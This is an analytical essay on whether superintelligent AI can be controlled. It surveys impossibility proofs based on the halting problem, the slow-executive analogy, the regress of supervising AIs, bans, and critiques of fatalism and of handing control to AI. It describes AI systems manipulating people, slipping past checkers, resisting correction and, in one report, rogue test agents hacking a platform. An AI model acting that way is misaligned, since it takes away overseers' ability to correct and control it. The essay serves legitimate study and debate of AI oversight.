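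Yampolskiy also doubts that people know what kind of control they want. Suppose a passenger tells a self-driving car to stop. A car that obeys literally might halt in the fast lane. At the other extreme, the car acts on what it believes the passenger would approve of, without waiting for a command. *On Controllability of AI* distinguishes four types of control along this range. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) summarises the dilemma as a choice between literal obedience, which is unsafe, and full delegation, under which people are no longer in control. Between these extremes, the car becomes safer by deciding more of what the passenger meant, which leaves the passenger with less control.

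The demand for perfection depends on the premise that the first serious failure is final. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) explains why people who hold this view accept that premise. They expect an out-of-control superintelligence to prevent anyone from replacing it or changing its goals, so switching it on would be irreversible. They also expect it to understand people well enough to talk them into doing what it needed, so cutting it off from machinery would not help much if it could still send emails.

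Others dispute this premise. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises, and compared Yampolskiy with Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the catastrophic risks are exaggerated. The two agree about the current state of the technology and both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about how fast AI will become more capable and whether people can recover from failures. LeCun expects gradual development, with a countermeasure for every new danger, such as a personal AI assistant that blocks manipulative messages as a spam filter blocks junk mail. If LeCun is right, developers can learn from their mistakes, as they do with other software. Yampolskiy answers that defenders can keep up for a while but not indefinitely, because an attacker needs to find only one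 opening.

### The slow chief executive

Anthony Aguirre directs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of uncontrolled superintelligence. In *Control Inversion*, Aguirre (2025) writes that meaningful control would require people to be able to understand the system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. The list resembles what Article 14 of the EU's AI Act already requires for high-risk systems, but Aguirre argues that people could achieve essentially none of it with a superintelligence.

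One argument for this view comes from Aguirre, who regards control as inherently adversarial because a system with its own goals has reason to get around the limits people set. Aguirre argues that such a system would plan better and faster than people do, so they would eventually lose, whatever restrictions they began with.

A second argument applies even if the system has no conflicting goals. Aguirre imagines a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the rate of the company. While the executive works one day, the staff work fifty, or ten weeks. An executive who spends a day reading the quarterly report therefore finishes it when most of the next quarter has gone. In his newsletter *Import AI 435*, Jack Clark of Anthropic (2025) explains that well-meaning staff, without rebelling, develop procedures to bypass the chief executive because the business cannot wait, and more and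 more authority moves to people who are available. Clark finds the analogy "quite persuasive".

The analogy extends the problem of the supervisor who has one second for each decision. Neither better working conditions nor good intentions on the company's side can solve it. The executive might approve of everything the staff did and still not be running the company. Aguirre therefore distinguishes control from alignment, a loosely defined term that usually means an AI system's goals match what people intend. An aligned superintelligence might treat people well, but people would depend on its goodwill.

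Aguirre also argues that the companies and governments building AI are racing one another and have economic reasons to delegate to it, so an organisation that waits for its slow human executive falls behind one that does not. Aguirre concludes that AI will increasingly "absorb" power from people instead of giving it to them as a tool does, and that the first organisation to build a superintelligence would not control it for long, if at all.

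People at the leading companies have conceded part of this. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, a briefing by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who wrote at OpenAI in 2023 that people "won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us". However, they meant that the methods of the time would not scale, and they called for scientific breakthroughs, which they evidently thought possible. How well supervision has worked since then has to be judged from experiments.

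*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) responds directly to the argument from speed. It argues that a new superintelligence would start with roughly the knowledge of its time and would have to learn about the physical world through experiments, where major advances take months or years. The paper calls the result an explosion in slow motion. In its simulations, institutional chokepoints (steps that require authorisation) slow a more intelligent agent disproportionately. A less capable agent already wastes much of its time on unproductive searching, so waiting for approval slows it less.

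This reply works best for things like drug trials and factories. It is weaker for software and mathematics, where an AI system can test an idea without building anything. A simulated chokepoint also holds because the programmers made it hold, whereas Aguirre predicts in the third argument that real organisations will remove such steps to save time. The paper does identify a gap in Aguirre's analogy, in which the slow executive loses authority only because the staff can already sign contracts and move money. A very fast AI system with no access to bank accounts, laboratories or power grids would first have to get that access from somebody.

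Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add that a widening gap between AI's capability and people's ability to control it does not by itself show that control is inadequate. Existing safeguards may be stronger than they need to be, or an arrangement may already be unsafe even if the gap is not growing. Whether control is adequate depends on which actions people permit a system to take, how bad the consequences could be, and whether anyone can intervene in time.

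### The halting problem

Yampolskiy sets out to prove mathematically that far more capable AI cannot be controlled. *On Controllability of AI* quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who observed that people sometimes call a thing "impossible" because they have a mathematical proof, and sometimes merely because they see no way to do it. Elsewhere, Yudkowsky warned people not to declare safe AI impossible before studying the problem in detail, because such a claim covers every possible design and one counterexample would refute it. Yampolskiy accepts this warning. The best-known attempt to prove that control is impossible builds on a result about ordinary computer programs.

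Some programs finish, such as one that adds two numbers and prints the answer. Others run forever, such as one that keeps counting upwards. For many programs nobody can tell at a glance which kind they are, so it would be useful to have a checker that could take any program and any input and always answer correctly whether the program eventually stops on that input. Deciding this for every program and input is called the halting problem, and in the 1930s the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no such checker can exist.

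The proof assumes that the checker exists and uses it to build a second program. The second program takes the code of any program and runs the checker to predict whether that program stops when its input is its own code. It then runs forever if the checker predicts that the program stops, and stops if the checker predicts that the program runs forever. When the second program is given its own code, it does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker is wrong. Since this works against any checker, no checker is right about every program.

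Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this to AI. They imagine a perfect harm-checker, which examines any program and its input and always answers correctly whether running the program would harm humans. A second piece of software would then block every harmful program and allow every harmless one. To show that the harm-checker cannot exist, they write a program of two lines:

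```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    execute T(I)
    execute HarmHumans()
```

Here T is any program, I is its input, and HarmHumans() is some routine that harms people and takes a finite time. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The first line runs T in isolation from the outside world, so that line cannot hurt anyone.
2. The computer reaches the second line only if T finishes. HaltHarm therefore harms people if T stops, and is harmless if T runs forever.
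3. Someone who wants to know whether T stops can give HaltHarm to the harm-checker without running it. The answer "harmful" means that T stops, and "harmless" means that it never does.
4. A perfect harm-checker would therefore solve the halting problem for every program. Turing proved that nothing can do this, so no perfect harm-checker exists.

The proof applies to any kind of harm. Developers have no precise definition of harm that a computer could apply, but the proof would hold even if they had one. It rests on a result from 1953, when the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice showed that no general procedure can decide whether a program's behavior has a given property, as long as some programs have that property and others lack it.

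Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from two lines of code to a superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligence can run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. Checking it would then be at least as hard as checking all programs, which makes perfect containment impossible. They add that approximate solutions remain possible. At best, people could make the error rate as small as they liked, but never zero.

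### Systems that change themselves, and rulebooks that stay fixed

Two papers from 2026 extend the argument. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) asks whether a safety certificate remains valid after a system rewrites itself. In the model, a fixed rule turns each version of a program into the next. Gumbau Mezquita proves that if this rule can break the safety property in at least one case, no procedure can decide for every program whether the next rewrite will change its safety status. The proof treats keeping the same safety status after a rewrite as a property of what a program does, and Rice's result covers all such properties.

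Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. The theorem does not fully support this, because it covers all programs, including unsafe ones, and knowing that a program is safe can sometimes be enough to tell whether its next version will be. In the paper's own example, a program is "safe" if it answers every possible input, and the rewrite leaves it with an answer to at most one. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, which makes the prediction trivial. With other rewriting rules, the problem remains even for programs known to be safe. Suppose that "safe" means answering one test question correctly, and that each new version answers this question the way the old version answered a different one. A certificate for the old version then does not show whether the new one is safe, and no general method can determine this.

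Gumbau Mezquita argues that having a second AI supervise the first only moves the problem. A supervisor that examines a limited part of the system's behaviour can miss a change that affects only a case it never examines. A supervisor powerful enough to represent everything the system might do is itself a general AI, so someone has to verify it too. Adding a third AI to watch the second raises the same question about the third, and however many are added, the last one remains unverified.

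The regress is a serious objection to anyone who promises a guarantee through layers of AI supervisors. But the proof assumes that every supervisor also rewrites itself, and the paper gives no good reason why it must. A company could freeze the supervisor's code. The frozen supervisor would still be unable to judge every possible program correctly, but nobody would have to predict how it would change. The company could also stop the supervised system after each change and test the new version before letting it continue, which takes time, or permit only a small set of changes. If none of the permitted changes can break the safety property, the theorem does not apply.

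Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a case closer to the automated review of coding agents. An AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper reads the code and decides which may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for what it allows and another for what it forbids, and it must back every decision with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle proves that the two rulebooks cannot both be complete.

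Suppose a program must never open a safe. A record of the program opening it proves a violation, but a thousand steps without opening it prove nothing about the next step. Monitoring can therefore catch every violation eventually, but no set of rules can confirm every program that complies. Other requirements are even harder to check. If every customer must eventually get an answer, the answers given so far don't show that the next customer will get one, and a long silence may be only a delay. For this kind of requirement, the gatekeeper can neither confirm every program that complies nor identify every program that doesn't.

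One of Pérez-Acle's examples uses Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. A program tests the even numbers in turn and opens the safe only if it finds an exception. The program is harmless if and only if the conjecture is true, which was an open question when the paper appeared in November 2026. The gatekeeper's rule is clear and the program is short, but nobody could certify the program as harmless.

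Real computers have limited time and memory, which removes the difficulty only in theory. Pérez-Acle shows that a time limit makes every rule checkable, but a checker that is always right must run some programs for nearly the whole time limit. Gumbau Mezquita makes a similar point with chess, which is finite but has roughly 10<sup>44</sup> positions, too many for any computer to examine.

### What follows from the theorems

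The theorems are about checkers that must be right about all possible programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, explains why this matters. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem can still be proved. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. Engineers routinely work out some of the consequences of running a specific piece of code, and they have sometimes proved that a whole operating system does what its designers specified.

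A checker also does not have to be right about every program if it errs only on the side of caution. It could approve only programs for which it has a proof of safety and reject the rest. Such a checker would reject the Goldbach program and many harmless programs, but it would never approve a dangerous one. Pérez-Acle similarly argues that a gatekeeper can still offer a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse, with the cases in between left open.

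So a developer can avoid the theorems' limits by building an AI that people can check. According to CSER, that means designing it not to run arbitrary programs inside itself. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark proposes letting neural networks learn a task, then extracting what they have learned into ordinary code with a proof of correctness. People would run that code instead of the network. Tegmark conjectures that more capable future networks will be able to export a larger share of what they have learned. However, such a proof covers only the requirements that somebody has managed to write down.

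Defenders of the impossibility argument reply that limiting AI to programs engineers can verify gives up what makes a superintelligence worth building. Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this proposal. They argued that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but that people want superintelligence for problems like epidemics, poverty and climate change. These problems call for powerful sensors, the whole world as input and an unrestricted programming language. Gumbau Mezquita makes the same distinction and calls any system that people can certify permanently a narrow AI. Yampolskiy adds, in the premises that Koçak and colleagues extracted, that a self-modifying system could store parts of its code outside itself, where no verifier would look.

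This reply has some force, but it relies on two meanings of "general". In ordinary speech, a general AI is good at a wide range of tasks, while in the theorems, a general system can run any program. CSER's researchers doubt that an AI needs to be able to run any program to be good at a wide range of tasks. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, but people mostly carry out procedures that serve some purpose. A very capable AI might likewise do nearly everything people want within limits that a checker can handle. Nobody has built such a system, so the question remains open.

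The lack of a guarantee also does not show that a system will cause harm. Alfonseca and colleagues give an example that counts against their own side. Nobody can prove that opening a phone app will not set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, yet people open apps routinely. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs and found that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical", meaning that it arises mainly with programs written to defeat the checker. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that whether a particular system ever becomes unsafe is an empirical question.

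Pessimists, though, think adversarial cases are the ones that matter. A superintelligence that wanted to get past a checker might search for gaps in the review process, which a phone app does not do, and experience with ordinary software would then be a poor guide. The computability theorems rule out a perfect guarantee for unrestricted systems, but they don't establish whether an imperfect check would be good enough. That depends on how such a system behaves, how quickly people could respond, and whether they could recover from a mistake.

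### Prohibition, and what to do if it fails

Most people who hold this view conclude that nobody should build a superintelligence, at least for now. Yampolskiy said in the interview, "The only way to win this game is not to play it." The Future of Life Institute organised a public call for a prohibition, and its *fli newsletter november 2025* (2025) gives two conditions for lifting it: broad scientific agreement that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) reports that the call has more than 133,000 signatures and notes that Britain's House of Lords debated a moratorium early in 2026.

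Supporters disagree about whether the first condition could ever be met. If Yampolskiy is right, scientists can never honestly agree that a superintelligence is controllable, so the ban would be permanent. Aguirre does not rule out control. *Keep the Future Human* predicts that people "absolutely will not control" superintelligence on the present course of development, but *Control Inversion* allows that developers might achieve control with formally verified systems whose abilities they expand gradually and with extreme care. To do so, they would have to reverse nearly all their current priorities. On that view, a ban would give researchers more time.

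The case for a ban is strongest if a failure could be permanent and nobody can say how likely it is, because going ahead then risks everything for some extra years of benefits. This argument does not depend on the theorems, so a person who thinks control is merely unproven can accept it. Campaigning for a ban assumes that people can still affect the outcome. The argument is weaker if a ban would bind only the most careful developers, or if many people would die during the delay whom a superintelligence could have saved.

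A ban also needs a definition of what it forbids, and the mathematics its supporters cite makes such a definition hard to apply. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that, by Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide whether a program is superintelligent, so people might not know when one had arrived. As with harm-checkers, a regulator does not need a perfect test and can err on the side of caution, for instance by forbidding systems that rewrite themselves without review. Some harmless systems would then be illegal, and their developers would object.

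Rost argues that governments should try to prevent unsafe superintelligence and also prepare in case prevention is incomplete or fails. If one country broke a ban, everyone else would need a plan. But by Rost's own analysis, such a plan would be hard to write, because existing institutions rely on the rulers and the ruled having roughly comparable minds. Parliaments can let a central bank set interest rates because politicians understand enough to judge its record and can take the power back. A superintelligence given authority over some area of policy would understand people far better than they understood it.

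Rost tests this arrangement against six requirements and finds structural failures in four. Better institutional design might fix two of them, the pressure to keep expanding the AI's mandate and the loss of resilience under stress. The other two need new political theory, because citizens could not follow the reasons for decisions or effectively contest a power permanently beyond them. Accountability, correction and limits on the mandate normally back one another up, but they would also weaken together because all three rely on people's ability to see what the system is doing.

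Rost's results suggest that people should avoid deliberately putting a superintelligence in charge of anything. Other preparations are less ambitious and apply earlier. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* proposes restricting what AI systems control, especially critical infrastructure, however intelligent they are. Even a system that could manipulate people would then have to get past technical and institutional safeguards to gain such control. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the path to catastrophe into stages, from the first failure through its spread to the point at which recovery is impossible, and observe that each stage needs its own explanation and offers its own chance to intervene. For example, a power company can keep manual controls that are not connected to any network, and train people to use them. That would not contain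 a superintelligence, but it would make it more likely that people could recover from a failure.

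## How criticism of oversight turns into fatalism

A fatalist thinks that nothing people do can affect how a failure ends, whereas a power company that keeps manual controls assumes that their actions can. Most critics of oversight start with evidence that a particular safeguard fails, and few start as fatalists, but some gradually move on to much broader claims.

Pessimists expect a bad outcome but, unlike fatalists, may still think that effort improves the odds. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano is one such pessimist. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, written in September, Christiano (2026) described a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", and judged that the AI industry was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He joined the board because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly.

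The claim that one kind of oversight fails is narrower than either view. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, for example, think that supervising AI agents wears people down and conclude that employers should change the job.

### The slide from criticism to giving up

Few people set out the slide into fatalism as an argument, but its steps are roughly these:

1. Oversight, as companies practise it now, often fails.
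2. Therefore no kind of oversight can work.
3. Therefore the outcome does not depend on what people do.
4. Therefore people may as well resign themselves, hand control to AI, or leave the matter to its developers.

Suppose a lifeguard misses most swimmers in trouble. The town could shorten the shifts or hire a second guard. If the current were too strong for any lifeguard to reach them, the town could still close the beach.

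There is good evidence that current oversight often fails. In Anthropic's test, human reviewers missed most of the planted dangerous commands. An AI classifier in the same test caught most of them, so the result depended heavily on who or what did the checking. More tests of this kind would make the finding about such human reviewers more certain, but would not show that other forms of oversight fail too.

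Showing that no oversight can work would require evidence that even the best arrangements fail. Trained reviewers with enough time and authority, backed by automated checks, would have to miss serious problems, and miss more of them as the supervised AI became more capable. A proof covering every possible design would also be enough, but the known impossibility theorems only rule out a checker that is right about every program. The claim may still be true of a superintelligence, but nobody can test that yet.

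Even then, the outcome would depend on whether anyone built a superintelligence, how soon, and what they connected it to. A fatalist needs evidence that these decisions make no difference, for instance that whenever one developer stops, another replaces it too quickly for the delay to matter. This is plausible when a company stops alone, because it has competitors, but much less plausible when governments act together, because they control borders, chips and electricity.

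Fatalism doesn't support the advice to give up either. If nothing people do makes a difference, then handing control to AI makes no difference. Anyone who recommends leaving the matter to the developers must think that the developers' choices make a difference, and so is fatalistic only about other people's choices.

### Resignation and handover

The clearest examples of resignation come from private conversations. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with a man who builds AI at a large company. The man expected an AI to rule over a permanently powerless humanity, and hoped it would be benevolent. He did not prefer this outcome, but saw no alternative once superintelligence arrived, "which we cannot stop at this point". He feared even more that everyone might die.

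*Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post by Teslo about people met in San Francisco, some of whom want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. They are fatalistic about their own choices but apparently not about a government's. The successionists, a smaller group, have a goal and are not resigned. They would accept or even welcome human extinction if something better took humanity's place.

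The man at the AI company was describing what critics now call handoverism. Some handoverists only predict that AI will end up directing humanity's future, while others want people to give it that role. The word spread in November 2026. A month earlier, in a lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had attacked the same outlook, calling it the industry's "silent consensus". The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that Ball said people hold this view because it feels inevitable to them, not because they agree that it is good.

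Competition is the best support for the forecast that humanity *will* hand over control. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon", also quoted by Mowshowitz, observes that betting on AI has been the best predictor of an organisation's success for decades, so organisations with all sorts of goals end up giving more of themselves over to it. Aguirre similarly predicts that AI will absorb power. But laws and agreements can alter competitive pressure by changing which choices succeed. Ball adds that people who share the consensus have overestimated the speed of the change. He argues that five or ten years ago they would have expected AI as capable as today's to cause far more unemployment than it has. That is a fair point about the past few years, but Ball concedes that he could be wrong about the future, particularly if companies run by AI begin to outcompete those run by people.

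The claim that humanity *should* hand over control is a moral one. Scott Alexander, a blogger widely read in Silicon Valley, has described five versions. In one, each person has an AI representative that votes as they would if they had thousands of hours to study every issue. In the most extreme, people satisfy themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned and ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in a guest post for the research group Forethought, wants most high-stakes decisions to be made by AI systems that revise their values through moral reflection. He considers this much better than keeping humans in control or making today's values permanent.

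People who argue this way aren't fatalists, because they think it matters a great deal which AI receives control and when. *AI 2040*, which Teslo considers the most concrete account of a handover, describes a lot of deliberate action, including a deal between the United States and China and a pause around 2035.

However, someone who believes that no oversight can work cannot consistently argue for handing control to a benevolent AI, because they would have no way to establish that it is benevolent enough to deserve control. Alexander's godlike AI would need to pass a more demanding check than any coding agent does, and pass it before people give up the power to correct a mistake. Teslo raises this problem, and also asks how most of humanity would consent to such a regime and what democracy would mean under it.

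It is unclear how many people in the industry support a handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports one. Teslo had been in San Francisco for three weeks when *Handing over humanity* appeared, so the figure is an impression rather than a survey result. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the idea in late November after the news site Axios reported that it was common inside the company. Mowshowitz finds the denial consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements, but Williams thinks that Amodei's writing and more explicit statements from other Anthropic leaders are evidence against it.

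### The belief that all oversight is theatre

Some critics instead give up on oversight because they think it exists for show. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, comes close to this when he describes Anthropic's attention to safety as "elaborate safety theatre". In his view, AI companies are really competing to build the most profitable models, and their safety teams give them moral cover.

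The motive he describes is real, but it doesn't show whether the safety work has any effect. A check installed to reassure customers can still stop dangerous commands. To show that a safeguard is theatre, a critic could remove it and find that harm stays the same, or go through a company's audits and find that none has ever delayed or changed a product. A critic who finds this has evidence against one safeguard and can demand a better one.

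O'Sullivan does not reject all oversight. He suggests that governments could make developers demonstrate safety before they release a system, and he wants workers and communities to have more power over AI. People who expect a law to fail don't necessarily give up either. In an article for Transforming Society, critics of the EU's AI Act predict that it will leave the most problematic aspects of AI unchallenged and consider moving from regulation to direct action.

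A general belief that governance is futile is harder to find in print than its opponents suggest. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) attributes it to some critical scholars of technology, citing books by Ruha Benjamin and Safiya Noble. But the paper also describes this school as favouring regulation and credits it with informing the EU's AI Act, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that regulation is futile.

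### Who gains when AI seems inevitable

O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, is mainly concerned with how the public comes to feel powerless. He argues that developers race to build superintelligence while warning that it could destroy humanity. The warning makes them look like reluctant guardians, the only people with enough knowledge to protect everyone else. That role gives them a reason to seek huge investment, little regulation and decisions by a small group. Each company can then justify its speed by pointing to a less careful rival.

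Forecasts help sustain this arrangement. O'Sullivan notes that people have promised human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since at least the mid-twentieth century. Such a date is close enough to justify investment now but distant enough to postpone accountability. The forecast can also bring about what it predicts. Investors fund the technology because it seems close, researchers follow the money, and governments put off regulation to avoid handicapping their own companies. Other approaches to AI then lack funds and staff, so the favoured approach looks like the only option.

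Developers and politicians tell citizens that the technology is too complex for them to understand and that slowing down would be irresponsible. O'Sullivan calls the result "learned helplessness", a psychological term for giving up after repeatedly having no control. People come to believe that they cannot shape technology democratically and must entrust it to engineers. O'Sullivan writes that when technology leaders say nobody can stop progress, they mean "you can't stop us". Developers gain from this helplessness even if the prediction is wrong, because people who feel helpless do not ask whether developers should be building the technology at all.

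O'Sullivan's main example of who holds power is the attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023. OpenAI's board had the formal authority to remove its chief executive. But employees threatened to leave, Microsoft, the company's main funder, offered to hire them, and Altman returned while the board members who had opposed him resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that money outweighed the board's duty to constrain the chief executive. The episode supports his view that a formal overseer can be weak, but it is poor evidence for inevitability, because the result depended on what a funder and a few hundred employees chose to do.

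Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, makes a simpler case in a podcast interview with the Carnegie Council, an American ethics non-profit. People build AI, she says, and they can build it differently or decide not to build it. But they talk about it as if it were weather. Someone going to the beach can check the forecast and take an umbrella but cannot change the rain. Policymakers who think of AI this way try only to deal with its consequences.

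Dignum points to choices that people overlook when they compare AI to the weather. Money invested in AI, including public money and pension funds, is not available for anything else. Developers could also use more systems based on explicit rules and causal relations, which she considers more transparent and easier to regulate than models trained on huge amounts of data. She acknowledges that a very small group makes most of these decisions. AI does resemble the weather for individuals outside that group, who cannot change its course alone, but people can change it by acting together through a parliament, a union or a court.

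Oldenburg and Papyshev cite an analysis of AI policy documents which found that the governments of China, the United States, France and Germany also presented AI as an inevitable and disruptive force.

O'Sullivan's argument is weaker on intent. He says that inevitability is "manufactured" and that superintelligence narratives serve a deliberate political purpose, but the fact that companies benefit from a belief does not prove that they invented it for that purpose. Teslo, who opposes handover, insists that the people she met hold their views sincerely. The warnings have also been awkward for the companies, since campaigners quote them in support of a ban. O'Sullivan could still be right about the effects, because sincere talk of inevitability may discourage people as much as cynical talk does.

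### Whether such messages make people passive

If O'Sullivan is right, hearing that superintelligence is inevitable should make people less willing to act. There is very little direct evidence for this, and the available studies of AI messages test something else. A good experiment would give two groups the same forecast, tell only one of them that nobody can prevent the outcome, and then measure whether people sign a petition, donate or write to a politician.

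*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) offers some evidence on whether frightening messages alone cause resignation. It reports a survey of 89 people before and after an event at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Afterwards, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was 70%, yet 96% agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. So people can be very pessimistic and still want action. But the respondents had chosen to attend, Soares co-wrote the book, and agreeing with a statement doesn't require acting on it.

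Another worry is that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already causing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people who read about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms. This counts against part of O'Sullivan's case, but most of his argument is about governments and funders, and the finding leaves open whether they neglect present harms.

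Alarming information can also increase support for restrictions. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) found in experiments that Americans who learned about deceptive uses of AI in elections were more likely to support a complete stop to AI development. Even among participants not given this information, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats supported a stop.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that messages about extinction mobilise people poorly, partly because people avoid reminders of death. In a test with 1,063 respondents, messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. Helplessness might explain this result, but disbelief might explain it equally well, or people might simply care more about their children's schooling than about a scenario they cannot picture. Comparing topics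 cannot show which explanation is right, so O'Sullivan's "learned helplessness" remains a plausible hypothesis that nobody has properly tested.

### What three narratives leave people to do

Oldenburg and Papyshev analysed one manifesto-like document from each of three camps in the debate about AI risk. They read each for its vision of the future, its view of society, the role it gives to science, and how much room it leaves for human agency. *The Problem* (2025), by MIRI, the institute where Soares works, represents those who fear extinction. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) represents the accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible. The research philosophy (2022) of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents the third camp, which concentrates on harm to marginalised people.

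| Text | What happens without the authors' remedy | Who can change course | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Superintelligence disempowers or kills everyone | Governments acting together | An international "off switch" for development |
| Andreessen | Regulation and fear bring stagnation | Entrepreneurs in free markets | Faster building with less regulation |
| DAIR | AI entrenches existing inequality | Affected communities | Community-led research and the refusal of harmful systems |

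They find determinism in the views of MIRI, Andreessen and DAIR. They call MIRI's account "explicitly fatalistic" because it presents doom as virtually certain without immediate and radical action. Andreessen celebrates individual freedom but treats free markets and new technology as the only way to achieve prosperity. DAIR openly rejects determinism, yet expects AI to reproduce existing hierarchies unless communities resist.

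The comparison is useful, but "fatalistic" is the wrong word. A text that predicts disaster *unless* governments act is a warning, and warnings make sense only if action can change the outcome. What the three texts have in common is that each recognises one route to a good future and dismisses most others. That narrowness may itself feed fatalism. Someone who accepts MIRI's forecast but thinks that the great powers will never agree on a halt has nothing left to try, and the same goes for a reader of DAIR who doubts that communities can outweigh large companies. (Three documents also can't represent three movements, and Oldenburg and Papyshev don't claim to know how such ideas reach policymakers.)

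As an alternative, they recommend sociotechnical pragmatism, which comes from *Competing narratives in AI ethics* (Watson, Mökander and Floridi, 2024). Watson and colleagues place it between two extremes. Sociotechnical dogmatism is the view that only better technology can fix society's imperfections, while sociotechnical skepticism stresses the unacceptable risks of AI. Both are deliberately simplified, and few people hold either in full. Watson and colleagues argue that strong skepticism is self-defeating, because strong skeptics blame technology for faults found in most large organisations and have no way to judge whether one policy is better than another.

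Specific criticism can show what to fix and how much fixing it would help. For example, researchers found racial bias in a health screening algorithm that affects millions of Americans, and simulations suggested that correcting it would nearly triple the number of Black patients who received attention for chronic illnesses. A critic who thinks all such systems are equally bad has no reason to prefer the corrected one.

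A pragmatic approach to oversight means finding out which arrangements reduce harm and changing those that don't. Oldenburg and Papyshev want governments to record AI incidents systematically, test policies in small pilots and give people better ways to complain and obtain redress. They note that few victims of AI incidents receive compensation, and that those who do usually rely on older laws, such as intellectual property law.

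This works well for a hospital's scanning software, because the hospital can learn from each missed bleed, tragic as it is, but it works badly if no one can recover from the first serious failure. Oldenburg and Papyshev reply that pragmatists can take precautions too. They point to the US nuclear regulator, which models rare disasters as well as updating its rules after accidents. They admit that people were still able to learn from nuclear accidents, and that it is unsettled whether the comparison holds for AI. For the largest risks, then, pragmatism needs an added safeguard, such as a limit on what developers may build before there is evidence that they can control it.

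### Rejecting inevitability is not a plan

Many people who think advanced AI can't be controlled are campaigning for limits on building it. Aguirre (2023), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, called superhuman general-purpose AI likely to be uncontrollable, but he didn't treat its development as inevitable. People can "choose to not do so", he wrote. He proposed hard limits on the computation that developers may use, with hardware security features to verify compliance. O'Sullivan and Dignum distrust talk of superintelligence, but they agree with him that not building it is an option.

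O'Sullivan's doubts about the technology look weaker now than when he wrote. He compared theories of superintelligence to medieval theology and said academic work on it lent authority to "speculative fiction". *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) recounts that by October 2026, AI systems had found critical vulnerabilities in some of the internet's core infrastructure. In July, hundreds of rogue OpenAI test agents hacked parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to The Harvard Crimson. Christiano notes that OpenAI has predicted AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. A government that treated loss of control as science fiction would now be ignoring these developments, even though none of them amounts to superintelligence.

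His political question is still open, and he said explicitly that it did not depend on whether superintelligence arrives. *AI: ‘Handoverism’. Who Decides?* (Parekh, 2026) observes that in practice a few companies set their own safety rules. Parekh thinks that for at least the next decade, control is more likely to pass to a handful of companies and the governments that regulate them than to an AI. This concentration of control matters more as AI becomes more capable.

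Saying that people should decide does not give them the means to do so. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Mowshowitz argues that most AI companies know a handover is unpopular but have no better solution, and that rejecting a handover is not in itself a plan. He discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak to keep people in control through AI monitoring, with well-behaved AI systems staying ahead of dangerous ones. This would still require a cap on the rate of progress, and according to Mowshowitz, Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. Mowshowitz considers every alternative to a handover worse except not building superintelligence, which would also need someone with the power to enforce it.

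## Communities and workers that govern their own data and AI

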